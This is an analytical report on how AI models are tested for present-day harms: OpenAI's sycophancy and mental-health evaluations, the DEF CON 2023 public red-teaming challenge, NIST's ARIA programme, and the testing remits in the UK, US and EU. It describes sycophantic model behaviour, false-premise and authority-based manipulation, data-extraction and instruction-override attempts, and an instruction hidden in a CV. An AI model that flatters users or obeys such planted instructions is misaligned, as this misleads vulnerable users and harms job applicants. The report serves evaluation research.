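In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported the first results on 12 November. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its October predecessor on both new tests. Early measurements in real use suggested a slight improvement on mental health but a possible decline on emotional reliance, though both measurements were very uncertain because undesirable answers are rare and the A/B tests were small. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it would investigate further.

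At that point the tests still used fixed conversations. Each test supplied a long exchange in which an earlier model had behaved badly, the new model wrote the next reply, and a grader judged it. This can measure whether a model recovers from a bad conversation, but not whether it would have let the conversation go wrong. Sycophancy can develop gradually, with each agreeable answer encouraging the user to go a little further.

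#### Simulated long conversations

OpenAI first reported results from simulated conversations in its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card*, published on 2 March 2026. Because the simulated user reacts to each reply, two models that start with the same user can end up in very different conversations. A grader then checks every reply, not only the last one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, gives scores for four successive Instant models. Subtracting each score from 100% gives the share of the model's messages that broke policy:

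| Area | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 18.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Self-harm | 15.8% | 2.4% | 7.6% | 8.7% |

Results improved greatly after GPT-5.1, then worsened somewhat. OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Instant as largely comparable with GPT-5.3 Instant, which is reasonable for self-harm. But the share of unsafe messages in that category had more than tripled since GPT-5.2. If a company compares each model only with the one before it, small declines can add up to a large one without any single release seeming unacceptable.

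For emotional reliance, the unsafe share rose about sevenfold between the last two models, but OpenAI said the change was not statistically significant. If so, this test is probably also too small to detect even fairly large changes reliably. The results also vary between runs. In March, OpenAI reported self-harm scores of 92.0% for GPT-5.2 Instant and 91.1% for GPT-5.3 Instant. In the May card, it reported 97.6% and 92.4% for the then-latest versions of the same two models, so the gap grew from about one point to more than five.

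In both March and May, OpenAI also checked how the new model behaved with real users before the full launch, and found no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm. That is some reassurance, but a small trial is most likely to miss the rare and serious cases.

Clinicians continued to influence the safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes, kept for a limited time, that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. Specialists in suicide prevention, self-harm and forensic psychology helped decide when the system should write a note and how long to use it. OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations, but did not give the rates before and after. By September, OpenAI was including this kind of context in some tests of GPT-6 Astra.

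#### Checks by outsiders

Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's private tests, but they can question the general method. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations about mental health, argues that most safety evaluations in this area rely on small, simulated test sets whose relationship to real use is unknown. Four of the six authors work at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot, so they have a commercial interest in how such products are judged.

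The criticism applies at least partly to OpenAI's simulated users. OpenAI calls them realistic, but its system cards include no comparison of their messages with those of people in crisis. A simulated user who tries hard to provoke a bad answer may also behave quite differently from a lonely person who returns every evening for months. The safety case would be stronger if an independent clinical team compared the simulations with a protected sample of real conversations.

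### Why OpenAI missed the problem

#### Missing expertise

A psychiatrist would probably have recognised the danger of a chatbot that tends to agree with a delusional user. OpenAI's hands-on testers were model designers, and the company admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. This supports involving people from outside the usual testing organisations.

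But OpenAI already had people who understood sycophancy. Alignment researchers had written about it for years, and the GPT-4 system card mentioned it in 2023. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had published tests for it in 2022. The following year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one, which is a good reason to be careful with thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI's rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and GPT-4o's original red team had noticed users talking as if they were attached to the model.

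Adding clinicians or fairness researchers to the external red team would probably not have helped either, because OpenAI used such teams for frontier models and products with risky new features, and it regarded the April update as fairly subtle. To make a difference, these experts would have needed a role in routine updates as well as major launches.

Expertise mattered more for the remedy. An alignment researcher can measure whether a model agrees too readily, but that measurement doesn't determine how the model should answer someone who is psychotic or suicidal. Clinicians could help with that, and their work affected what was released because OpenAI used it to change the model and its tests. It is less clear that their work produced new findings, since OpenAI had already chosen the areas to work on and the clinicians confirmed the choice.

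#### Missing measurement

The best-supported explanation for the failure is that the update was not tested for sycophancy before release. Some testers sensed a problem, but they had only their impressions, and the test scores were favourable. A poor result on a sycophancy test would have given them a specific reason to delay the update, and suitable methods for such a test already existed.

This explanation is still incomplete, because OpenAI chose what to measure. Measurement also cannot guarantee a different outcome. Since adding the new tests, OpenAI has released models that did somewhat worse on them, usually after judging that the decline was small, uncertain or absent in real use. Some of those decisions may have been right, but they show that without a fixed limit on test results, the same company still makes the final decision and has the same interest in launching.

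#### Commercial pressure

OpenAI's account shows that positive responses from users who tried the update influenced the company's decision to launch it. This could cause harm without anyone putting profit above safety, because the company treated users' approval as evidence of quality when the fault was that the model's answers were aimed at winning approval.

The stronger claim, that OpenAI knowingly accepted the danger to keep people engaged, rests mainly on allegations that no court has ruled on. The quick rollback counts somewhat against it, because OpenAI withdrew a version that its trial users had liked. The company also published an unusually detailed account of its mistakes.

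Outside pressure may have helped produce the remedy. OpenAI announced the clinicians' role a week after the Raine family sued, and it first mentioned the simulated conversations in the same post as its response to the litigation. The timing is only suggestive, since the research on emotional reliance had begun before the first of these suits. The lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users give OpenAI no reason to measure bias, however, and fairness researchers cannot count on a similar crisis to create one. In May 2026 OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.5 Instant gave more stereotyped answers to users with typically male or female names, but the Astra card four months later had no such section. GPT-5.5 Instant and Astra belong to different product lines, so this may not reflect a decision to drop the test.

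## Public red teaming and field testing: DEF CON 2023 and NIST's ARIA programme

OpenAI chose the fairness researchers and clinicians who worked on its models. Two American projects instead opened testing to people who mostly belonged to neither the ethics nor the existential-risk community. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a large hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots from eight developers produce unwanted output. A year later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot that compared deliberate attacks with ordinary use.

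### The challenge at DEF CON

Three groups organised the Generative Red Team challenge: the nonprofit SeedAI, the hacker community AI Village, and Humane Intelligence, a testing organisation co-founded by the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI provided models. The 2,244 participants included 220 community college students, and the nonprofit Black Tech Street brought more than 60 residents of Tulsa's historic Greenwood district.

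Chowdhury led the design of the tasks, working with the companies, the White House and civil society groups, and the public did the testing. An ethics researcher therefore had more influence over the questions here than in OpenAI's red teaming.

Each person at DEF CON had 50 minutes to complete as many of the 21 tasks as possible. If everyone used one full session, they spent about 1,870 hours in total, close to the highest estimate for GPT-4's red team. But GPT-4's testers had at least 10 hours each, while anyone who tried all 21 tasks had an average of less than two and a half minutes per task.

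The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the wording of every task. Some tasks tested security, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Others asked for false information, such as a US law that does not exist. To test for bias, participants had to make the model call one group of people less valuable than others, state a falsehood based on a stereotype, or treat a minority and a majority inconsistently because of "overcorrection". Other tasks were on excusing practices such as child marriage and on secretly watching someone.

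#### What the participants found

The organisers published their report in April 2024. The success rates below come from ITPro Today's account, and the conversation counts come from the slides.

| Task | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect maths | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invented places | 1,069 | 61% |
| Hidden credit card number or administrator access | 3,728 | More than half |
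| False information about US law | 435 | 45% |
| Overcorrection for a minority group | 191 | 40% |
| One group less valuable than others | 773 | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

These rates are shares of submitted conversations. Participants submitted a conversation only when they thought they had succeeded, which they did 6,384 times in 17,469 conversations. The 24% therefore means that about a quarter of the claimed successes on that task counted, not that the models insulted a group in a quarter of attempts. Some tasks are also easier to judge than others. Anyone can check a sum, but people may disagree about whether an answer makes a group seem less valuable.

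The easiest way to mislead a chatbot was to start from a false premise. When one participant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy, the model described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer. By contrast, telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts.

The report's executive summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), adds that people who sounded authoritative could get a model to agree with their false claims. Ordinary users often share their preferences and personal details with a chatbot, so they might unintentionally steer it towards the answer they want. The models usually matched the harmfulness of aggressive users' questions but did not push the users further, and in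 a few cases calmed things down.

#### What was new and what developers did with it

The tasks covered problems the organisers already knew about, so the event was better suited to comparing known weaknesses than to finding new ones. The finding about agreeable answers comes closest to being new. Alignment researchers had already published tests for sycophancy, but the DEF CON data came from more than two thousand people talking to models in their own words. METR and Apollo Research would probably not have looked for it, since they study different risks.

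Yet this finding seems to have had little influence on OpenAI's release process. OpenAI took part in the challenge, but a year after the report appeared, it launched the GPT-4o update without testing it for sycophancy.

The report suggested that developers use the data as a benchmark, such as for measuring how often a model refuses requests. Its executive summary does not mention any changes to models. The dataset did not identify which company's model produced each answer, and some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied systems with extra safety layers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the data which company had a problem or whether it fixed it. Employees of Google and Cohere helped write the report, so at least those two companies could have used the results.

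The organisers of the 2024 sequel dealt with this better. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model, and how a panel from OLMo's safety programme decided whether to change its documentation. Participants earned cash if they showed that the public needed clearer information about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called the event less flashy and more procedural than the first. A successful report now had a definite consequence, but OLMo was not a frontier model, and changing its documentation did not make the model safer.

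### The weaknesses of red teaming

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined the research literature and six red-teaming exercises, including the one at DEF CON. They found that organisers often had vague aims and differed widely in whom they chose as testers, what access they gave them and what they did with the results. Companies may use red teaming well in private, but Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting it as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater".

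They also criticise short sessions with members of the public or paid crowdworkers, who tend to choose harms that are easy to produce and leave complicated ones untested. The DEF CON figures partly support this. The credit card, maths and administrator tasks, all with success rates above half, attracted 31% of conversations. The three bias tasks together attracted just under 10%, hardly more than maths alone. But attempts to elicit false information about the law succeeded fairly often and still attracted few people, so hackers may have preferred tasks like finding a secret number because they make better puzzles.

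Reporting was inconsistent too. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. Companies usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers, but not what they paid experts.

Feffer and colleagues respond with a list of questions for organisers to answer:

- Before the exercise: which version of the model will people test, for which harms, and how much risk is acceptable? Who is on the team, and what might they overlook?
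- During the exercise: how much time, computing power and access do the testers have, and what are their instructions?
- After the exercise: who will see the results, who must fix the problems, and how will anyone check that the fixes work?

A developer could easily publish its answers in the system card. The question about acceptable risk would probably make the most difference, because answering it would effectively set a public threshold. The organisers of DEF CON 2023 defined their tasks clearly, but they had no panel like the one in 2024 to decide what should follow from a finding.

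#### The strain on red teamers

To test whether a model will produce hateful, violent or sexual material, someone has to ask for it and read the answer. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, compare this work with content moderation on social media, where companies and the public overlooked poor conditions and psychological harm for years. They warn that AI companies may repeat the mistake because outsiders know little about who does the testing and how it affects them.

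Working conditions depend on who the testers are. Employees usually have secure jobs, but may be unable to refuse an assignment or to speak publicly about it. Contract workers, often overseas, have less protection. Anthropic once hired several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make a model "behave badly" and to judge whether its answers were harmful. People from marginalised groups may face an extra burden when companies ask them to explain their own marginalisation.

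Volunteers may get nothing. The three DEF CON winners each received a graphics processor worth about $4,500, or $13,500 in total. At the $100 an hour that most of GPT-4's red team earned, the participants' time would have cost up to $187,000. Many of them presumably enjoyed it, and the winner called it "really fun", so the comparison is better evidence of the work's value than of exploitation. Volunteering for fifty minutes at a conference is also very different from months of full-time exposure.

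Gillespie and colleagues wrote an essay rather than an empirical study, so they do not estimate how many red teamers suffer harm. The parallel with moderation is still reason enough to take precautions. Companies could let testers refuse a topic without losing pay, limit the hours they spend on disturbing material, and pay for counselling that continues after a contract ends. They could automate known attacks so that people do not have to repeat them. They could also report the conditions of red teamers, data labellers and moderators, which most companies do not do.

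Another precaution is to replace disturbing tasks with harmless ones, which was NIST's approach in its pilot.

### ARIA's three levels

NIST's programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), evaluates applications built on AI models. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of evaluation:

1. In **model testing**, evaluators send a fixed set of prompts to confirm that the application can do what its maker claims.
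2. In **red teaming**, people try to break its guardrails, the rules on what it must provide and what it must withhold.
3. In **field testing**, people use it for an ordinary purpose and then describe the experience in a questionnaire.

The pilot used three everyday tasks as stand-ins for more serious risks. In *TV Spoilers*, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, as a proxy for protecting private or dangerous information. *Meal Planner* stood for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. *Pathfinder*, a travel guide, stood for the risk that a model confidently states falsehoods.

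Meal Planner illustrates the three levels of testing. For model testing, evaluators used eight fixed requests about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including one that mentioned nut allergies. Red teamers tried to get a recipe containing a forbidden ingredient. Field testers planned a meal to suit their own needs, then reported whether the advice conflicted with those needs and whether they were likely to cook the meal.

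Harmless tasks let members of the public take part without special security or distressing material, though they are less convincing as evidence about bias. A recipe that ignores someone's allergy shows that the application failed to follow instructions, but not whether it treats people worse because of their race or sex.

#### The pilot and its results

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. Humane Intelligence ran the public red teaming online in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*).

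In the full pilot report, NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications, which it calls A, B and C. The scores run from 0 to 10 and measure how far an application fell short of valid and reliable performance, so a higher score is worse. Each application did a different task, so only the scores within a row are comparable.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
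| A (Pathfinder) | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B (TV Spoilers) | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C (Meal Planner) | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each level of testing gave the worst score for a different application, so an evaluator who relied on any single level could have been too optimistic about the other two. Application B did worst in field testing because the people using it were less satisfied than NIST's annotators, who read the conversations afterwards. The annotators rated its field tests at 3.58 and its red teaming at 3.75, but the field testers' questionnaire answers produced a score of 5.00, which raised the average for that level.

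These results are early. NIST has not yet added a measure of uncertainty to the scores, and each level uses partly different questions. The annotators reviewed only 508 conversations across all three levels. A sample of that size would more likely than not miss a problem that affects one conversation in a thousand.

Annotators found even simple failures hard to judge. In 630 cases they gave a definite answer on whether an application had broken a guardrail, and 29% of those answers were yes. In another 111 cases they could not tell. In a smaller set of calibrated judgments, only 18% were yes. Annotators who sometimes cannot tell whether a chatbot has broken a rule about plot twists or recipes will probably find bias even harder to judge.

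#### The unpublished exercise

The 30 highest scorers in the online red teaming won places at a second event, held at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. Kennedy and colleagues report that two teams attacked systems from four owners, including a video generator and a tool that answers questions about documents. The teams worked through six categories from a published list of generative AI risks and judged whether the list was useful for red teaming. One participant with a humanities doctorate wrote in the blog post *Red Teaming 2* that plain language was often enough to get round the systems' safeguards.

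WIRED reported in August 2025 that the teams had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, but that NIST had never published its report on the exercise. Unnamed sources told the magazine that NIST withheld the report to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. In 2025, Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom worked at Humane Intelligence, still referred only to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner".

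This exercise may have produced more new findings than the other project, but outsiders cannot check how serious they were or whether the usual testers had missed them. The four system owners may have fixed the problems, but fairness researchers and other companies with similar systems could not learn from the findings.

#### ARIA's present state

ARIA still exists, but NIST now emphasises helping others use the method. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) described the programme as providing resources for organisations to evaluate their own systems. On 18 September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs ARIA, while CAISI manages the institute's agreements with frontier developers.

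ARIA does not certify products, as GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes, and nobody has to act on its scores. Its influence therefore depends on organisations choosing to run all three levels of testing, although field testing takes more time and people than testing with a set of prompts.

NIST has also started a separate programme that tests models on unseen data. NIST (2026) says this will reduce the risk that test questions have leaked into training. This should make scores more reliable, but the programme resembles only the first of ARIA's levels.

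Singapore has repeated its public exercise. Humane Intelligence and the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran the first in late 2024, on cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries. The second, in 2026, involved more than 80 experts and was also multilingual, but IMDA tested for data leaks rather than stereotypes.

### Which harms prompts can reveal

ARIA's levels help separate harms visible in a model's answers from harms that appear only when people use the model. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls these first-order and second-order effects. A biased or inaccurate answer is a first-order effect, while what people do with the answer, and what happens to them as a result, are second-order effects. Schwartz had earlier helped design ARIA.

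| Harm | What prompts can reveal | What requires evidence from use |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of memorised personal data | Whether the model reproduces it | Whether someone exploits it |
| Discriminatory decisions | Whether the model scores similar people differently | Who gets the job, loan or benefit |
| Surveillance at work | Whether the model agrees to help | Whether employers do it, and how it affects workers |
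| Job loss | Which tasks the model can do | Whether employers cut jobs as a result |

Memorised data is the clearest example of a problem that testers can find by prompting a model. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from the language model GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. They did not need to observe ordinary users. The credit card task at DEF CON differed slightly because it tested whether a model would reveal information that the organisers had planted.

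Surveillance is harder to test for. In 1,114 conversations at DEF CON, participants tried to get instructions for secretly watching someone. Refusing those requests would not protect a warehouse worker whose manager asks a model to summarise a log of everyone's breaks. That request looks like routine office work, and the harm depends on what the manager does with the summary.

ARIA's field testing would not detect job loss either, because each person used an application only briefly. The programme's December 2024 design document mentions workforce effects only as a possible later addition. To study these effects, researchers would need employment records from before and after a company adopted an AI system.

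#### A hiring tool at all three levels

Suppose an employer wants to use a model to score job applications from two equally qualified groups of people.

To test a model, evaluators could write pairs of applications that differ only in the name, using names common in each group. If the second group's average score were lower by a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), a few hundred pairs would be enough to detect the gap.

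Red teamers would try to make the tool discriminate. A fairness researcher might ask it to favour applicants without career breaks, which would disadvantage many mothers without mentioning sex. A security specialist would more likely hide an instruction to the model in a CV. Both could find serious weaknesses, but they wouldn't learn how many recruiters or applicants would try the same thing.

In field testing, recruiters would use the tool to fill realistic vacancies while researchers recorded whom they invited to interview. The effect of the gap would depend on the pass mark. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the results are:

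| Share of first group that passes | Share of second group that passes | Second group's rate as a share of the first's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 84% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 65% |

A long-standing American rule of thumb treats a figure below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. The same model, with the same bias, would satisfy that rule at one employer and break it at another, because each employer sets its own pass mark. The developer cannot find that mark by testing the model.

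Recruiters' behaviour also affects who gets interviewed. Suppose the tool was unbiased and shortlisted 20 people from each group, but recruiters trusted its recommendations less for the second group and interviewed 15 people from the first group and nine from the second. The process would be unequal even though the tool had passed its model test. If recruiters instead noticed a biased score and corrected it, the model test would overstate the harm.

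#### What ethics researchers could add to model tests

Fairness and accountability researchers could considerably improve the first two levels. They could choose which groups to compare, suggest indirect forms of discrimination to test for, such as the career-break rule, and object when a stand-in like Meal Planner does not measure the bias it is meant to represent. They could also estimate how much harm a measured gap would cause at different pass marks, which would help a developer decide how small the gap must be before release.

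Even skilled testers cannot use prompts to find out how many people a hiring tool has wrongly rejected, whether employers are using a model to watch their staff, or how many jobs have disappeared. Measuring those harms requires access to the organisations that use the model, usually after its release. A seat on a developer's red team does not provide that access, and an employer should not take a good bias score from such a team as evidence that its own hiring is fair.

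## How official remits set the scope of testing

Governments can demand records and access that a developer's red team never gets, but a public testing body works on the subjects its government assigns. Britain, the United States and the European Union have each put those subjects in writing. Britain has told its institute not to focus on bias. The American centre's mission does not mention bias, although a separate federal purchasing policy covers political bias. The EU lets developers decide whether discrimination by their models is serious enough to assess in full.

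### Britain's change from safety to security

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the UK institute in 2023. According to The Independent, he promised that it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme ones. In February 2024 the Guardian reported that the institute's early work had found racial bias in an image generator.

A year later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Its subjects would include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Yet Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

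For frontier testing, Kyle was largely right. In November 2024, before the British institute was renamed, it and its American counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards, but not bias. The change did affect what staff could propose, though. Since February 2025, a manager who wants to refuse a proposal to test a model for bias has been able to cite Kyle, while the researcher proposing it in 2024 could have cited Sunak's promise in support.

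Kyle's defence was that other parts of government dealt with bias. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a ministerial statement, cites his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The challenge was a competition that offered up to £400,000 of government money to projects in fields such as recruitment and health care. By comparison, the government had given the institute's forerunner an initial £100 million. The competition was also not a programme for testing frontier models before release.

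Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned", The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change disappointing in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

Later evidence supports their worry that no body would be properly responsible for bias. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which described British AI law as patchy, with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. The committee asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. The government made no commitments by its deadline to reply, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry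 of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

#### The present harms it still studies

The AI Security Institute still studies some present harms. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it surveyed 2,028 people chosen to match the UK census and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. It also studied a Reddit forum about AI companions during service outages. In one outage, posts per hour rose to about 30 times the average, and many users described anxiety, low mood or disturbed sleep.

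Surveys and forum posts cannot establish what the chatbots caused, so the institute also ran randomised trials. In a four-week trial, about 2,000 British adults talked to a model every weekday, and the researchers varied how warm and sociable it was. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen reports that people in the institute's long-term studies wanted more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. They became most attached to models that were moderately relationship-seeking. The emotional conversations brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

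The institute studied persuasion by measuring people's political attitudes before and after they talked to a model. Larger models changed attitudes more, and training a model specifically to persuade had a greater effect than making it larger. The same methods tended to make models less accurate. In a separate experiment, however, people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet.

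The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* says that the institute's Societal Resilience Team prioritizes risks that current or near-term frontier models make possible, that could cause serious harm, and that the team can feasibly track and reduce. The team began with overreliance on AI in critical systems, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and financial instability. Discrimination by a widely used model could meet all three criteria, so the obstacle is the minister's decision, not the team's criteria.

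Some questions about prejudice are still tested as security questions. The institute's Challenge Fund paid for *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study of how chatbots might contribute to extremism. The study covered three areas, which were antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. A fairness researcher could contribute a good deal to such a study. But it examines how a model responds to people with hateful views, and a model could pass while still scoring job applicants unequally.

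Even on its chosen subjects, the institute depends on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make them share models. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The first was that nobody had defined which harms and levels of risk were acceptable. If Parliament writes those definitions, it will have to decide whether to include discrimination.

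### The American centre and "woke AI"

The American institute underwent a similar change in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. CAISI's new mission was to test for national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign systems and oppose what the department considered burdensome regulation abroad.

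Commentators disagreed about how much the centre had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed that its core mission would continue under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie has the better case on what the centre tests, since biology and cyberattacks were already central in 2024. Carvao is more convincing on the centre's purpose, because a body that must also promote American AI abroad has a reason to avoid embarrassing American companies.

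The mission does not mention loss of control either, although the words "such as" mean it could be included. This omission counts against the claim that the existential-risk community sets the agenda everywhere. The American list looks more like the work of people concerned with national security, who share some of that community's fears but not its central one.

The centre received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the same three examples of demonstrable risks as before. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the centre have also been asked to report informally to a White House office,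 which raised concerns about their independence. This may be a more practical change than the new name.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a voluntary White House framework for testing models' hacking abilities. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had not published the framework.

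#### A federal rule about political bias

The federal government regulates one kind of bias through its purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump signed the *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, which requires language models that agencies buy to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It cites the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The order gives vendors some latitude in how they comply and allows exceptions for national security systems.

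Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies had to review existing contracts and update their internal policies by 11 March 2026 (Government Executive, 2025). The US Department of Energy (2026) put the memo into effect in May 2026 with a document of the same title.

Developers can lose federal contracts under this policy, which gives them a commercial reason to test for political slant. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such tests within four months of the order, though they already had a reason to test because their customers are politically divided. The policy gives developers no comparable reason to check whether a model ranks women's applications lower. It may even discourage some remedies. OpenAI's 2022 fix for DALL-E 2, which added a race and gender to users' prompts, might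 well have counted as ideological under these rules.

CAISI has tested a rival country's models for political slant. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek echoed misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. So the centre can measure a social property of a model's answers when its mission requires it.

#### The three bills before Congress

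Three proposals in Congress could replace these voluntary arrangements, but none is law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Bearing on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Would depend on what the regulator chose to evaluate |
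| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Could delay a launch over a present harm only if the approval test covered it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Could give companies a financial reason to test for some present harms |

A law that let a regulator block dangerous models would not by itself require anyone to test for bias, privacy loss or poor working conditions. The regulator would also be part of the department that directs CAISI to focus on national security, so it would be unlikely to add these harms to its testing unless the law named them.

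The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing present harms. A company that could be sued if its agent leaked a stranger's medical records would want to test for such leaks. The rule would probably be less useful to a job applicant rejected on a model's advice, because the employer made the decision. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could still require bias tests.

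### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety and security chapter must always assess four risks:

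- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations

Discrimination is not on that list, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The code gives non-discrimination, privacy and public mental health as examples. If a developer concludes that discrimination by its model is a systemic risk, it must evaluate the risk, decide how much of it is acceptable, add safeguards where needed and, with some exceptions, bring in outside evaluators. The code does not require any of these steps if the developer concludes otherwise.

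The code's November 2024 draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. In March 2025 the drafters moved discrimination to a list of additional risks that developers could consider. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, objected that companies would have little reason to assess a risk labelled optional. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also objected, and Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process over the code's treatment of reliable information.

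Developers and their trade associations objected that the drafts demanded more than the Act did, and Meta gave this reason when it refused to sign the final code. The Act gives them some support on discrimination. It limits systemic risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, but much weaker systems also discriminate, including the algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care.

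But the Act's definition also refers to a model's reach and to effects on fundamental rights. If thousands of employers use the same frontier model to read applications, an applicant it marks down may face the same bias at all of them. An older tool used by a single employer could not have that effect. Whether this makes the harm specific to advanced capabilities is open to legal argument, and under the code the developer decides first.

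The Act deals with discrimination more directly in products built for sensitive purposes. Software for hiring or judging creditworthiness can count as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality and human oversight. This approach suits harms that depend on how a model is used, but the duties fall mainly on the company supplying the product, which may know little about how the underlying model was trained.

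### What a different staff could change

Hiring fairness researchers would have quite different effects in the three places:

| Arrangement | Position of bias | What new staff could influence |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Ruled out as a focus | How the institute studies fraud, persuasion and emotional dependence |
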